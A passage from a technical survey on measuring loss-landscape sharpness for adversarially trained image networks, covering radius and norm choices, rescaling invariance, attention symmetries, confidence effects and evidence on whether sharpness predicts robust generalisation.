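1. **Choose several radii in advance.** For layerwise relative limits on CIFAR-10, 0.00075, 0.0015, 0.003 and 0.006 would cover the range that Stutz and colleagues tested. Add the training radius of any network trained with SAM or AWP.
2. **Run a pilot on networks outside the comparison.** Train at least one method several times. A radius is too small if the differences of interest disappear among fluctuations, and too large if most networks become confidently wrong or repeated runs of one method differ as much as different methods do.
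3. **Search separately at each radius,** with the same effort for every network. Start one search at each larger radius from the worst point found at the smaller one.
4. **Report the whole curve,** along with the robust loss at the trained weights. State whether each radius is absolute or relative, and whether it applies to each layer or to all weights together. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, point out that weight matrices and other weights may need separate radii when different norms measure their perturbations. In that case, report both.
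5. **Give the ranking at every radius.** If it reverses, report the reversal.
6. **If a single radius is necessary, choose it on one set of networks and test it on another.** Otherwise, picking the radius with the strongest relation to robustness will exaggerate that relation.

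## Choosing the norm and the shape of the perturbation region

The norm defines how to measure the size of a weight change, so a radius means little without one. It also sets the shape of the allowed region, which may be a ball, a box, or a shape that extends further along larger weights. The choice matters because many different weight settings make the network compute exactly the same function, yet their sharpness differs greatly under some norms.

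### The rescaling objection

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. Multiplying every weight in one layer by $c$ and dividing every weight in the next layer by $c$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. Because the output is also unchanged on attacked inputs, rescaling can sharpen a minimum of the adversarial loss in the same way as one of the clean loss.

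The smallest example has one positive weight in each of two layers and the loss

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2 .$$

Every point with $ab = 1$ is a minimum and gives the same function, but $\lambda_{\max}$ there equals $a^2+b^2$, which varies from point to point. It is 2 at $(1, 1)$, 9.11 at $(3, \tfrac{1}{3})$, and about a million at $(1000, 0.001)$.

Worst-case sharpness with a fixed radius has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length equals the radius and enlarge the second layer to compensate. The allowed region then includes the point where the first layer is zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss is therefore at least the loss of the best constant output, which is about 2.3 for ten equally common classes. In the small example with a radius of 0.1, the largest rise in loss is about 0.011 at $(1, 1)$ but at least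 0.5 at $(0.1, 10)$.

Looking at more than the sharpest direction doesn't solve this, because rescaling a deep network can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. Measuring the volume of the region with nearly constant loss doesn't work either. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network with non-zero layers, so it can't be used to compare minima.

Rescaling can also make a network with normalisation layers look flatter. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, the curvature falls by a factor of $c^2$. This explains why $\lambda_{\max}$ fell to about a quarter when Stutz and colleagues doubled their convolutional weights and rose about fourfold when they halved them. Layerwise worst-case sharpness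 hardly changed in either case.

The rescaling argument doesn't rule out a relationship between sharpness and generalisation among the networks that training finds, since training isn't designed to produce misleading rescalings. But training settings affect the size of the weights, so measuring sharpness with a fixed radius can confuse differences in weight size with differences in the shape of the loss.

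### Regions that scale with the weights

The usual remedy is to let the allowed region grow and shrink with the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, gave a condition under which this works. Let $T_w$ be a diagonal matrix that sets the scale for each weight, and allow a perturbation $v$ if $\|T_w^{-1}v\| \le \rho$. Let $A$ be a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. Sharpness is the same at $w$ and $Aw$ if

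$$T_{Aw}^{-1}A = T_w^{-1}.$$

The proof is short:

1. If $v$ is allowed at $w$, then $Av$ is allowed at $Aw$, because $T_{Aw}^{-1}Av = T_w^{-1}v$.
2. The perturbed weights $Aw + Av$ equal $A(w+v)$, which gives the same function as $w+v$.
3. The two regions therefore contain the same functions and have the same highest loss.

Nothing in the proof depends on which loss is used, so it covers the robust loss.

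With elementwise scaling, $T_w$ contains the absolute value of each weight. This multiplies each Hessian entry $H_{ij}$ by $|w_i||w_j|$. In the small example, every entry of the scaled Hessian is $(ab)^2 = 1$, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(3, \tfrac{1}{3})$.

Layerwise scaling uses the length of a whole layer for all of its weights, and filterwise scaling uses the length of each filter. The three schemes survive different changes:

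| Change that leaves the function the same | Fixed radius | Layerwise | Filterwise | Elementwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one ReLU layer by $c$, divide the next by $c$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply a whole layer before batch normalisation by $c$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply one filter before batch normalisation by $c$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply one ReLU unit's input weights by $c$, divide its output weights by $c$ | No | No | Partly | Yes |
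| Mix query and key weights in an attention layer | No | No | No | No |

A region that is only partly relative doesn't remove the problem. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, where $\epsilon$ sets the region's size and the added 1 gives every weight a fixed allowance. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a weight of 0.001 can still drop to zero, so the argument of Dinh and colleagues applies to this region, although Stutz and colleagues object that Dinh and colleagues ignored it. The layerwise region of Stutz and colleagues has no fixed allowance.

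Under elementwise scaling, a weight of exactly zero can't move, however much moving it would raise the loss, and a tiny weight can hardly move. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every scale for numerical stability, which lets such weights move but makes the invariance only approximate.

### Why layerwise scaling fails for single units

Consider a network with one input equal to 1, two hidden ReLU units with input weights $a = (1, 1)$, and one output with weights $b = (1, 1)$. Under a layerwise limit, $a$ can move by up to $\xi\|a\|$, and the output changes by $\|b\|$ per unit of movement in the worst direction. To first order, the output can therefore change by $\xi\|a\|\|b\| = 2\xi$. Perturbing $b$ instead gives the same result.

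Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 leaves the function unchanged but gives $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (\tfrac{1}{3}, 1)$. Perturbing either layer can now change the output by $3.33\xi$. If the loss is quadratic in the output, it rises 2.8 times as much as before the rescaling. For a general factor $c$, the output can change by $(c + 1/c)\xi$, which has no upper limit. The rescaling objection therefore applies again when single units are rescaled.

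Filterwise scaling fixes this only for the first layer. If each unit's incoming weights count as one filter with its own limit, perturbing the first layer changes the output by $2\xi$ both before and after the rescaling. The output unit's filter contains weights from both hidden units, and the rescaling shrinks only one of them, so perturbing that filter still changes the output by $3.33\xi$. Kwon and colleagues' condition fails whenever the rescaled unit's outgoing weights belong to filters that also contain other units' weights, although they present filterwise scaling as a general remedy for rescaling single units.

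Elementwise scaling fully compensates for the rescaling. If each weight can change by a fraction $\xi$ of its size, perturbing either layer changes the output by $2\xi$ in both versions. The same holds for other activation functions with a scaling rule. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes units whose output is multiplied by $c^p$ when their input is multiplied by $c$. Multiplying their input weights by $c$ and dividing their output weights by $c^p$ leaves the function unchanged, and the elementwise limits scale with the weights.

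Stutz and colleagues could not have detected this weakness with their test, because they multiplied all the convolutional weights by the same factor. Trained networks can differ in how evenly each layer's weight is spread over its units, and layerwise sharpness partly reflects that difference. A useful check is to repeat the measurement with elementwise limits and see whether the networks keep the same sharpness ranking.

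### How much scaling helped on the clean loss

Kwon and colleagues tested whether scaling the region makes sharpness a better guide to the gap between test and training loss. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all networks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. They also calculated it for networks that differed in only one training setting. These results from 2021 are for the clean loss:

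| Networks compared | L2, fixed | L2, scaled | L∞, fixed | L∞, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Different batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Different learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Different weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Different dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

Scaling helps mostly with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and hardly matters for batch size or learning rate. Stronger weight decay tends to leave smaller weights, so a fixed radius is larger relative to them and the network looks sharper, even if it generalises better. This probably explains the negative correlations, and it is how the objection by Dinh and colleagues arises in practice.

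The improvement did not hold for larger models. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* measured elementwise sharpness on 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found that the sharpness had a close to zero or negative correlation with clean test error. Removing the effect of weight size therefore does not guarantee a useful measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) likewise notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

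### L2, L∞ and the √k conversion

After setting the scale for each weight, one must choose how to combine the changes. Let $u_i = v_i/|w_i|$ be the relative change in weight $i$. An L2 limit restricts the total length, $\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2} \le \rho$, so the allowed region is a ball in these scaled coordinates. An L∞ limit restricts each change separately, $|u_i| \le \rho$, so the region is a box.

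For $k$ weights, the two norms satisfy

$$\|u\|_\infty \le \|u\|_2 \le \sqrt{k}\,\|u\|_\infty .$$

The L2 ball of radius $\rho$ fits inside the L∞ box of the same radius, and the box fits inside an L2 ball of radius $\sqrt{k}\,\rho$, where $k$ is the number of weights. For a network with 11 million weights, $\sqrt{k}$ is about 3,317. An L∞ radius of 0.002 lets every weight change by up to 0.2%. The L2 ball that contains this box has a radius of about 6.6, so it also lets a single weight change by 660% if no other weight moves. Multiplying the radius by $\sqrt{k}$ gives the two regions the same maximum perturbation length, but their shapes still differ.

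The difference can reverse a ranking. Let $\tilde g_i = g_i|w_i|$ be the gradient after elementwise scaling. To first order, the loss can rise by $\rho\|\tilde g\|_2$ in the ball and by $\rho\|\tilde g\|_1$ in the box, where $\|\tilde g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose two networks have 100 weights each, so that $\sqrt{k} = 10$:

| Scaled gradient | L2, radius $\rho$ | L∞, radius $\rho$ | L2, radius $10\rho$ |
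|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 10, the rest zero | $10\rho$ | $10\rho$ | $100\rho$ |
| 100 entries of 0.5 | $5\rho$ | $50\rho$ | $50\rho$ |

The first network is twice as sharp as the second under L2, but the second is five times as sharp as the first under L∞. Converting the radius gives the second network, whose gradient is evenly spread, the same sharpness under both norms, but the first network's sharpness still differs between them.

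Stutz and colleagues combine the two ideas by using an L2 norm within each layer and a separate limit for every layer. To first order, the loss then rises by $\xi\sum_l \|w^{(l)}\|\|g^{(l)}\|$. Each extra layer adds a term to this sum, which matters when comparing networks of different depths.

The best norm for measuring sharpness need not be the best one for training. In Kwon and colleagues' results, the average correlation over the four training settings was higher for scaled L∞ sharpness (0.626) than for scaled L2 sharpness (0.429). Yet they found L2 more suitable for training, as Foret and colleagues had with unscaled regions.

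### The spectral norm

The L2 and L∞ norms treat a weight matrix as a list of numbers. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. If a perturbation $E$ of a layer's weights has a spectral norm of at most $\rho$, the layer's output before the activation changes by at most $\rho$ times the length of its input.

An L2 limit of $\rho$ guarantees this too, but under it, a larger perturbation in one direction leaves less room for the others. A spectral limit allows the full size $\rho$ in every direction at once. To first order, the largest rise in the loss under a spectral limit is $\rho$ times the sum of the gradient matrix's singular values, which measure the gradient's strength in each direction. With singular values of 3 and 1, the rise is $4\rho$ under the spectral norm and $3.16\rho$ under L2. For a $512 \times 512$ matrix, a spectral limit of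 $\rho$ allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to $22.6\rho$.

Zhong and colleagues tried spectral perturbations in SAM. They combined them with ordinary optimisers (AdamW for a vision transformer, and stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, for a ResNet-50) and with Muon, which gives the directions of each matrix update roughly equal size. Clean validation accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, was:

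| Weight perturbation | Transformer, AdamW | Transformer, Muon | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-50, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26% | 74.95% | 77.35% | 77.05% |
| L2 | 79.17% | 79.97% | 77.99% | 77.84% |
| Spectral | 78.71% | 80.23% | 77.77% | 78.55% |

Spectral perturbations gave higher accuracy than L2 perturbations with Muon, but lower accuracy with the ordinary optimisers. The better norm for training therefore depends on the optimiser. These accuracies don't directly measure the robust loss, and they don't show which norm gives the best measure of sharpness for a finished network.

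The rescaling objection also applies to a fixed spectral radius. Dividing the perturbation's spectral norm by the layer's own corrects for rescaling of whole layers but not of single units. Layerwise L2 scaling has the same limitation.

### Biases and normalisation parameters

Biases need separate treatment. Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies its bias by the same factor $c$ as its input weights, which is a reason to limit each bias's perturbation relative to its size. But adding the same constant to all of a classifier's output biases changes these limits while leaving its probabilities unchanged. With a relative limit of 1%, an output bias of 0.1 can move by only 0.001. If we add 100 to every output bias, it can move by about 1.

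Kwon and colleagues therefore concluded that biases need constant limits to keep shifts from affecting sharpness. But constant limits bring back the rescaling problem for hidden units. One could use relative limits for hidden biases and constant ones for output biases, with a separate radius for each.

Stutz and colleagues give each layer's biases their own relative limit, so biases that are all close to zero can hardly move. They also exclude the batch normalisation parameters, and this exclusion can only lower the true worst-case sharpness.

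At test time, batch normalisation usually replaces the batch's mean and standard deviation with stored averages. Rescaling the weights before the normalisation layer then leaves the function unchanged only if the stored values are rescaled too. A weight perturbation may also have a larger effect when the stored values stay fixed than when the network recomputes them. Any report of sharpness should state whether the researchers fixed or recomputed these values.

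### Attention layers

Transformers have symmetries that elementwise scaling does not account for. An attention layer compares tokens, the pieces of its input, by computing a score for each pair. The scores depend on the query weights $W_Q$ and the key weights $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. *A Modern Look* considered multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by it, which leaves sharpness measured with elementwise scaling unchanged. But the product also stays the same when $W_Q$ is replaced with $W_Q M^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_K M^\top$, for any invertible matrix $M$.

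Suppose each token is a single number and the query weights are $(1, 1)$. Key weights of $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and $(3, -2)$ both give a query-key product of 1, so the function is identical. If every key weight may change by up to a fraction $\xi$ of its size, the product can change by up to $\xi$ with the first key weights and $5\xi$ with the second, so elementwise scaling makes the second version look much sharper.

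Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that value and output weights have the same symmetry as query and key weights. Together, these symmetries make half of the parameter space redundant in an attention layer with four square matrices of the same size.

Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all weight settings that the symmetry connects as a single point. It measures perturbations with a norm that the symmetry can't change and moves the weights along curved paths suited to that norm. For query and key perturbations $V_Q$ and $V_K$, one of their two norms equals

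$$\sqrt{\|V_Q W_K^\top\|^2 + \|W_Q V_K^\top\|^2}.$$

It measures how much each perturbation changes the product that the layer uses. In the example above, both versions have the same first-order sharpness.

Da Silva and colleagues compared geodesic sharpness with elementwise sharpness on the clean loss. The values are Kendall correlations with the generalisation gap, or with test loss for the diagonal networks, which are simple linear models with two weights per input:

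| Models | Elementwise | Geodesic, two norms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 language models (BERT), text classification | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The correlations became stronger in every case, which suggests that the symmetries had hidden part of the pattern. But the sharper image models had smaller generalisation gaps, while the sharper language models had larger ones. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this difference limits the measure as a predictive tool until someone can explain it.

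More recently, *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines sharpness without the redundant directions that symmetries create. It proves that if SGD training is stable near a solution, with stability defined to ignore the same symmetries, then this sharpness has an upper bound.

Another approach is to judge sharpness together with weight size. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that rescalings which lower one often raise the other, so a combined measure is harder to manipulate. This works well for weights before normalisation, because doubling them quarters the curvature and quadruples their squared length. It doesn't work in the two-weight example, where moving from $(3, \tfrac{1}{3})$ to $(1, 1)$ lowers both sharpness and weight size.

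No scheme makes sharpness fully independent of how the weights are parameterized. Dinh and colleagues also showed that a change of variables can make a given minimum flatter or sharper without changing the function. Elementwise scaling is itself close to such a change of variables, because a given small relative change in a positive weight changes its logarithm by the same amount whatever the weight's size.

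### Confidence

Weight scaling can't remove the effect of confidence, because confidence is part of the function the network computes. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 keeps the predicted label the same for every input but makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes both the loss and its sharpness.

With two classes, the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is the correct label's score minus the other label's score, so it is negative when the network is wrong. For the robust loss, $m$ is the margin after the attack. If changing the last layer by a share $\xi$ moves the margin by $\xi|m|$ in the harmful direction, the loss rises by about

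$$\frac{\xi\,|m|}{1+e^{m}} .$$

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | $0.27\xi$ |
| 10 | 0.00005 | $0.0005\xi$ |
| −5 | 5.0 | $5\xi$ |

Higher confidence therefore makes the loss flatter on examples that the network gets right by a clear margin and sharper on those it gets wrong. For example, multiplying all scores by 10 changes a margin of 1 to 10, which reduces the rise in loss by a factor of about 600. The same scaling changes a margin of −0.5 to −5, which makes the rise 16 times as large.

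This matters especially for the robust loss. Under attack, the baseline of Stutz and colleagues misclassified 62.8% of test images but only 10.7% of training images. Higher confidence could therefore make the robust loss sharper on test examples and flatter on training examples.

Their network trained with label smoothing shows how large the effect may be. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by training a network to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 1. The network's robust error was 61.2%, hardly better than the baseline's, but its worst-case sharpness was 2.72, compared with 6.48 for the baseline. Lower confidence probably explains much of the difference, although label smoothing may also have changed the network in other ways.

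### Logit normalisation and its limits

One way to reduce the effect of confidence is to normalise the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. *A Modern Look* divides them by their standard deviation across the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}},$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean logit. Multiplying all logits by 10 also multiplies the denominator by 10, so the result stays the same.

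The normalisation also limits the network's confidence. With ten classes, the highest possible probability is about 0.76, reached when one logit is higher than the other nine and those nine are equal. The loss on any example then lies between about 0.28 and 5.5. The baseline's peak robust loss of about 10.4 is outside this range, so normalised and ordinary sharpness values are not comparable.

Logit normalisation also discards information, because it rescales every example separately. Logits of $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0, \dots, 0)$ become identical, although the first prediction is almost certain and the second is close to uniform. A weight change that moves one logit by 0.2 would hardly affect the first prediction but could change the predicted class in the second. A network that is uncertain on many examples may therefore look very sharp after normalisation. The formula also divides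 by zero when all of an example's logits are equal.

For the robust loss, the input attack should target the normalised loss too, because inputs chosen to maximise the ordinary loss may not maximise the normalised loss.

Normalisation did not make sharpness a good predictor of clean test error in *A Modern Look*. For the 56 vision transformers, the correlation was close to zero or negative with or without it. Normalisation is more useful for checking whether differences in output scale explain a ranking. Another check is to measure robust error at the worst weights found, with a fresh attack on the inputs. If one network's robust loss rises much more than another's but their robust errors rise equally, the difference in sharpness may come mostly from confidence.

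## Does measured sharpness predict robustness on new data?

Among networks trained against the same attack, those with a flatter robust loss tend to have a lower robust loss on new examples. The relationship is weaker for worst-case than for average-case sharpness, and it has clear exceptions. Differences in the networks' confidence probably explain part of the relationship.

### The correlation across training methods

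In the main study, Stutz and colleagues trained more than 70 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing the training method or one of its settings each time. The methods included AWP, TRADES, AutoAugment, extra unlabelled images, label noise (random labels on some training examples) and weight clipping (a cap on the size of every weight). By default they trained without early stopping. They measured robust loss and sharpness on the same 1,000 test examples.

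Across these networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in robust loss, and worst-case sharpness for about 29% (the squares of the correlations).

Here are ten of the networks, in order of worst-case sharpness:

| Training method | Worst-case | Average-case | Robust error |
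|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 0.69 | 0.49 | 54.0% |
| Constant learning rate | 0.90 | 0.44 | 62.9% |
| Label noise | 0.93 | 0.33 | 56.2% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 1.20 | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| Weaker attack during training | 2.33 | 1.15 | 67.1% |
| AWP, radius 0.01 | 2.68 | 0.35 | 54.3% |
| Weight clipping | 4.57 | 0.41 | 56.5% |
| Baseline | 6.48 | 1.21 | 62.8% |
| Batch size 8 | 12.27 | 1.55 | 58.2% |
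| AWP, radius 0.001 | 13.82 | 1.44 | 58.7% |

AutoAugment and AWP (at the larger radius) have almost the same robust error, although AWP's worst-case sharpness is nearly four times AutoAugment's. The network trained with a constant learning rate is one of the flattest, yet its robust error is as high as the baseline's.

Some of the scatter is due to chance. Retraining alone changed the baseline's worst-case sharpness by about 1.4, so a one-point gap between two networks may not reflect a real difference.

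The relationship is more consistent within a single method. Raising AWP's training radius from 0.001 to 0.005 and then 0.01 cut worst-case sharpness from 13.82 to 4.46 and then 2.68, and robust error fell from 58.7% to 55.0% and then 54.3%. Tighter weight clipping also lowered both worst-case sharpness and robust error, but it raised average-case sharpness.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least some flatness, average-case or worst-case, to be robust. Their best networks are consistent with this, since all those with a robust error below 57% had an average-case sharpness of 0.62 or less, about half the baseline's. But the networks trained with batch size 8 and with weak AWP were sharper than the baseline by both measures, yet their robust error was more than 4 points lower.

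### How much of it is robust overfitting?

Stutz and colleagues also recorded each method's robust error with early stopping. Their averages for three groups of selected networks suggest that sharpness mostly reflects how badly each method had overfitted by the end of training:

| Robust error at the end | Worst-case sharpness | Average robust error at the end | Average robust error with early stopping |
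|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | 2.00 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| 57% to 60% | 2.90 | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| 60% or more | 4.67 | 61.0% | 54.4% |

With early stopping, the sharpest group does better than the middle group and is within a point of the flattest. These sharpness values would therefore be little help in choosing a method if training will be stopped early.

Overfitting may also be a common cause of high sharpness and poor robustness. The baseline misclassified only 10.7% of training images under attack, compared with 43.1% for the AWP network and 47.9% for AutoAugment. Methods that keep a network from fitting its training examples closely may lower its sharpness and improve its robustness without the first causing the second.

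### The shared-confidence objection

The correlation is between the robust loss on a set of test examples and the rise in that loss on the same examples. Confidence affects both, because greater confidence makes the loss higher and steeper wherever the network is wrong, as the margin calculation in the previous section showed.

Suppose an attacker can fool a two-class network on 60% of test images. The margin under attack is −2 on those images and 2 on the others. Multiplying all the network's scores by a constant changes its confidence but none of its answers. If a weight perturbation can move every margin by a share $\xi$ of its size in the harmful direction, then for small $\xi$:

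| Scores multiplied by | Robust error | Robust loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.91 | $0.55\xi$ |
| 1 | 60% | 1.33 | $1.15\xi$ |
| 2 | 60% | 2.42 | $2.39\xi$ |

Loss and sharpness rise together although the attacker succeeds equally often against all three networks.

The constant-learning-rate network seems to be a real case of lower sharpness without lower robust error. Its worst-case sharpness is 0.90, compared with about 6.5 for the baseline, and its robust loss is 1.92, compared with 3.91, but its robust error matches the baseline's. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering the robust loss has little effect on robust error while the loss is above about 2.3, the level of random guessing.

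Robust error offers a partial check, because it ignores how confident the wrong answers are. The paper's summary table gives figures for 19 networks, mostly the best version of each method. These correlations can be calculated from them:

| | With robust loss | With robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The average-case correlation drops sharply, which suggests that confidence inflated it. The worst-case correlation hardly changes. With robust error as the outcome, average-case sharpness loses its advantage. However, 19 selected networks are too few to be sure of this, and the selection leaves out the exceptions in the first table.

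### Training examples are the harder test

There is little reason to predict robustness from sharpness on test examples, because anyone who has the labels can attack those examples and measure the robust loss directly. This takes less computation than also searching for weight perturbations. Sharpness would be more useful if its value on training examples indicated how robust the network will be on new ones.

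In the study by Stutz and colleagues, average-case sharpness on training examples correlated positively with robust test loss, though less strongly. This is evidence that confidence is not the whole explanation. The baseline gets most training images right even under attack, and high confidence flattens the loss on images that a network gets right by a clear margin. If only confidence mattered, overfitted networks would look flat on training examples but have high test loss, making the correlation negative.

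The argument is weaker than it looks because the random perturbations were half as long as the weights. A perturbation of that size can make the model misclassify many training images, and high confidence makes the loss steeper on misclassified images. Repeating the test with small worst-case perturbations and with robust error as the outcome would be more informative.

### What AWP shows

A correlation across training methods can arise from anything that differs between them. In an intervention, researchers change one part of the training procedure and keep the rest the same. If robustness then improves by more than chance variation can explain, the change caused the improvement.

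*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports such an experiment. Adding AWP to plain adversarial training raised the best robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under a PGD attack from 52.79% to 55.39%. L1 and L2 weight penalties and data augmentation with mixup and cutout did no better than early stopping.

The gains held for other training methods and under AutoAttack, on larger networks:

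| Method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART (extra weight on misclassified examples) | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other data | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST (extra unlabelled images) | 59.53% | 60.05% |

The standard deviation over five runs was below 0.40 points, so chance does not explain most of these gains. The smallest gain, for RST, is not much larger than 0.40 points.

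These results show that AWP improves robustness, but not that lower sharpness is the reason. AWP also computes its training gradients at perturbed weights and makes the training examples harder to fit. In the paper's experiments, it also produced weights that were smaller and more symmetrically distributed in the deeper layers. Any of these changes could contribute to the improvement in robustness.

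Other results in the same paper show that a flatter landscape doesn't always mean higher test robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest robust generalisation gap of the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness. The early-stopped network resisted attack on only about 60% of training images, about 20 percentage points fewer than at the end of training. Test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap, so a small gap is of limited use when training robustness is low. Training robustness was also low with the largest AWP radius.

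A cleaner experiment would vary sharpness while holding training robustness and confidence fixed. The batch-size result of Stutz and colleagues shows why these controls matter. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 8 is also an intervention, and it lowered robust error while nearly doubling worst-case sharpness.

### Adversarial training can sharpen the landscape

Yamada and colleagues proved that adversarial training sharpens the weight landscape in a special case of logistic regression, where a classifier chooses between labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. If flatness meant robustness, adversarial training should flatten the landscape instead.

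If an attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the most harmful move lowers the correct label's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The robust loss on one example is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{u}), \qquad u = -y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\| .$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives the wrong label under attack, and let $\hat w = w/\|w\|$. Differentiating twice gives

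$$H = q\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\big(I - \hat w \hat w^\top\big) + q(1-q)\,a a^\top, \qquad a = -yx + \varepsilon \hat w .$$

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the gradient, which is $qa$, vanishes on every example separately. Then $a = 0$, so $yx = \varepsilon\hat w$.
2. It follows that $u = 0$ and $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the second term of the Hessian disappears.
3. The remaining Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along $w$ and of $\varepsilon/(2\|w\|)$ in every other direction.
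4. Assume that the networks being compared have weights of equal length. The one trained with the larger $\varepsilon$ then has the larger eigenvalues.

In Step 1, all the examples lie at a single point or its mirror image, and the attack reduces every prediction to chance. The first term of the Hessian does not depend on this very unusual setup. It arises because the attack changes direction as the weights rotate, and it is zero when $\varepsilon = 0$. In a realistic network, $q$, $\|w\|$ and the second term also change with $\varepsilon$, so we can't tell from the formula alone which trained network will be sharper.

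The experiments give broader support. For a classifier that told handwritten zeros from ones, the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with $\varepsilon$, while training on random noise hardly sharpened the landscape. For ResNet-18, both the sharpness and, in most cases, the gap between training and test accuracy grew:

| Training $\varepsilon$ | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Gap on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
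| 0 | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 4/255 | 12.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 8/255 | 12.8 points | 19.1 points |
| 16/255 | 22.0 points | 31.3 points |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needs lower sharpness to generalise better, but their logistic regression results do not support this. At the largest $\varepsilon$, where the landscape was sharper, accuracy under attack was higher on test examples (96.64%) than on training examples (95.40%). In the ResNet-18 experiments, each gap was measured at a different attack strength, so the task became harder as the landscape became sharper.

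Sharpness is a poor basis for comparing the robustness of networks trained with different $\varepsilon$. The network trained with $\varepsilon = 0$ had the flattest landscape, but setting $\varepsilon = 0$ is ordinary training, which gives almost no robustness.

*S2AP* (2025) cites the AWP paper as evidence that adversarial training implicitly minimises sharpness. The AWP paper showed something narrower, that early stopping and newer training methods flatten the landscape relative to plain adversarial training. *S2AP* applies the idea to pruning, the removal of weights from a network. It aims to make pruned networks more robust by minimising sharpness with respect to the scores that decide which weights to keep.

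### Evidence from the clean loss

Researchers have tested sharpness more widely on the clean loss than on the adversarial loss, with discouraging results. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compares the sharpness of networks with the same architecture, measured on training examples. It distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

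Neither hypothesis held for transformers. The 56 image transformers from the previous section showed no useful correlation, although test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on a task where errors ranged from 45% to 95%. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches.

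The paper then trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of 1% or less, so that slope would matter less. Sharpness correlated well with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but not across augmentation groups, where two versions of the measure gave correlations of 0.30 and −0.36. For the transformers, one version gave a correlation of −0.68.

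One explanation is that sharpness partly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks, so flatness goes with better generalisation when a high learning rate helps, as it can for ResNets trained from scratch. When researchers adapt a pre-trained model, a high learning rate can damage what the model has already learned, and flatness then goes with worse results.

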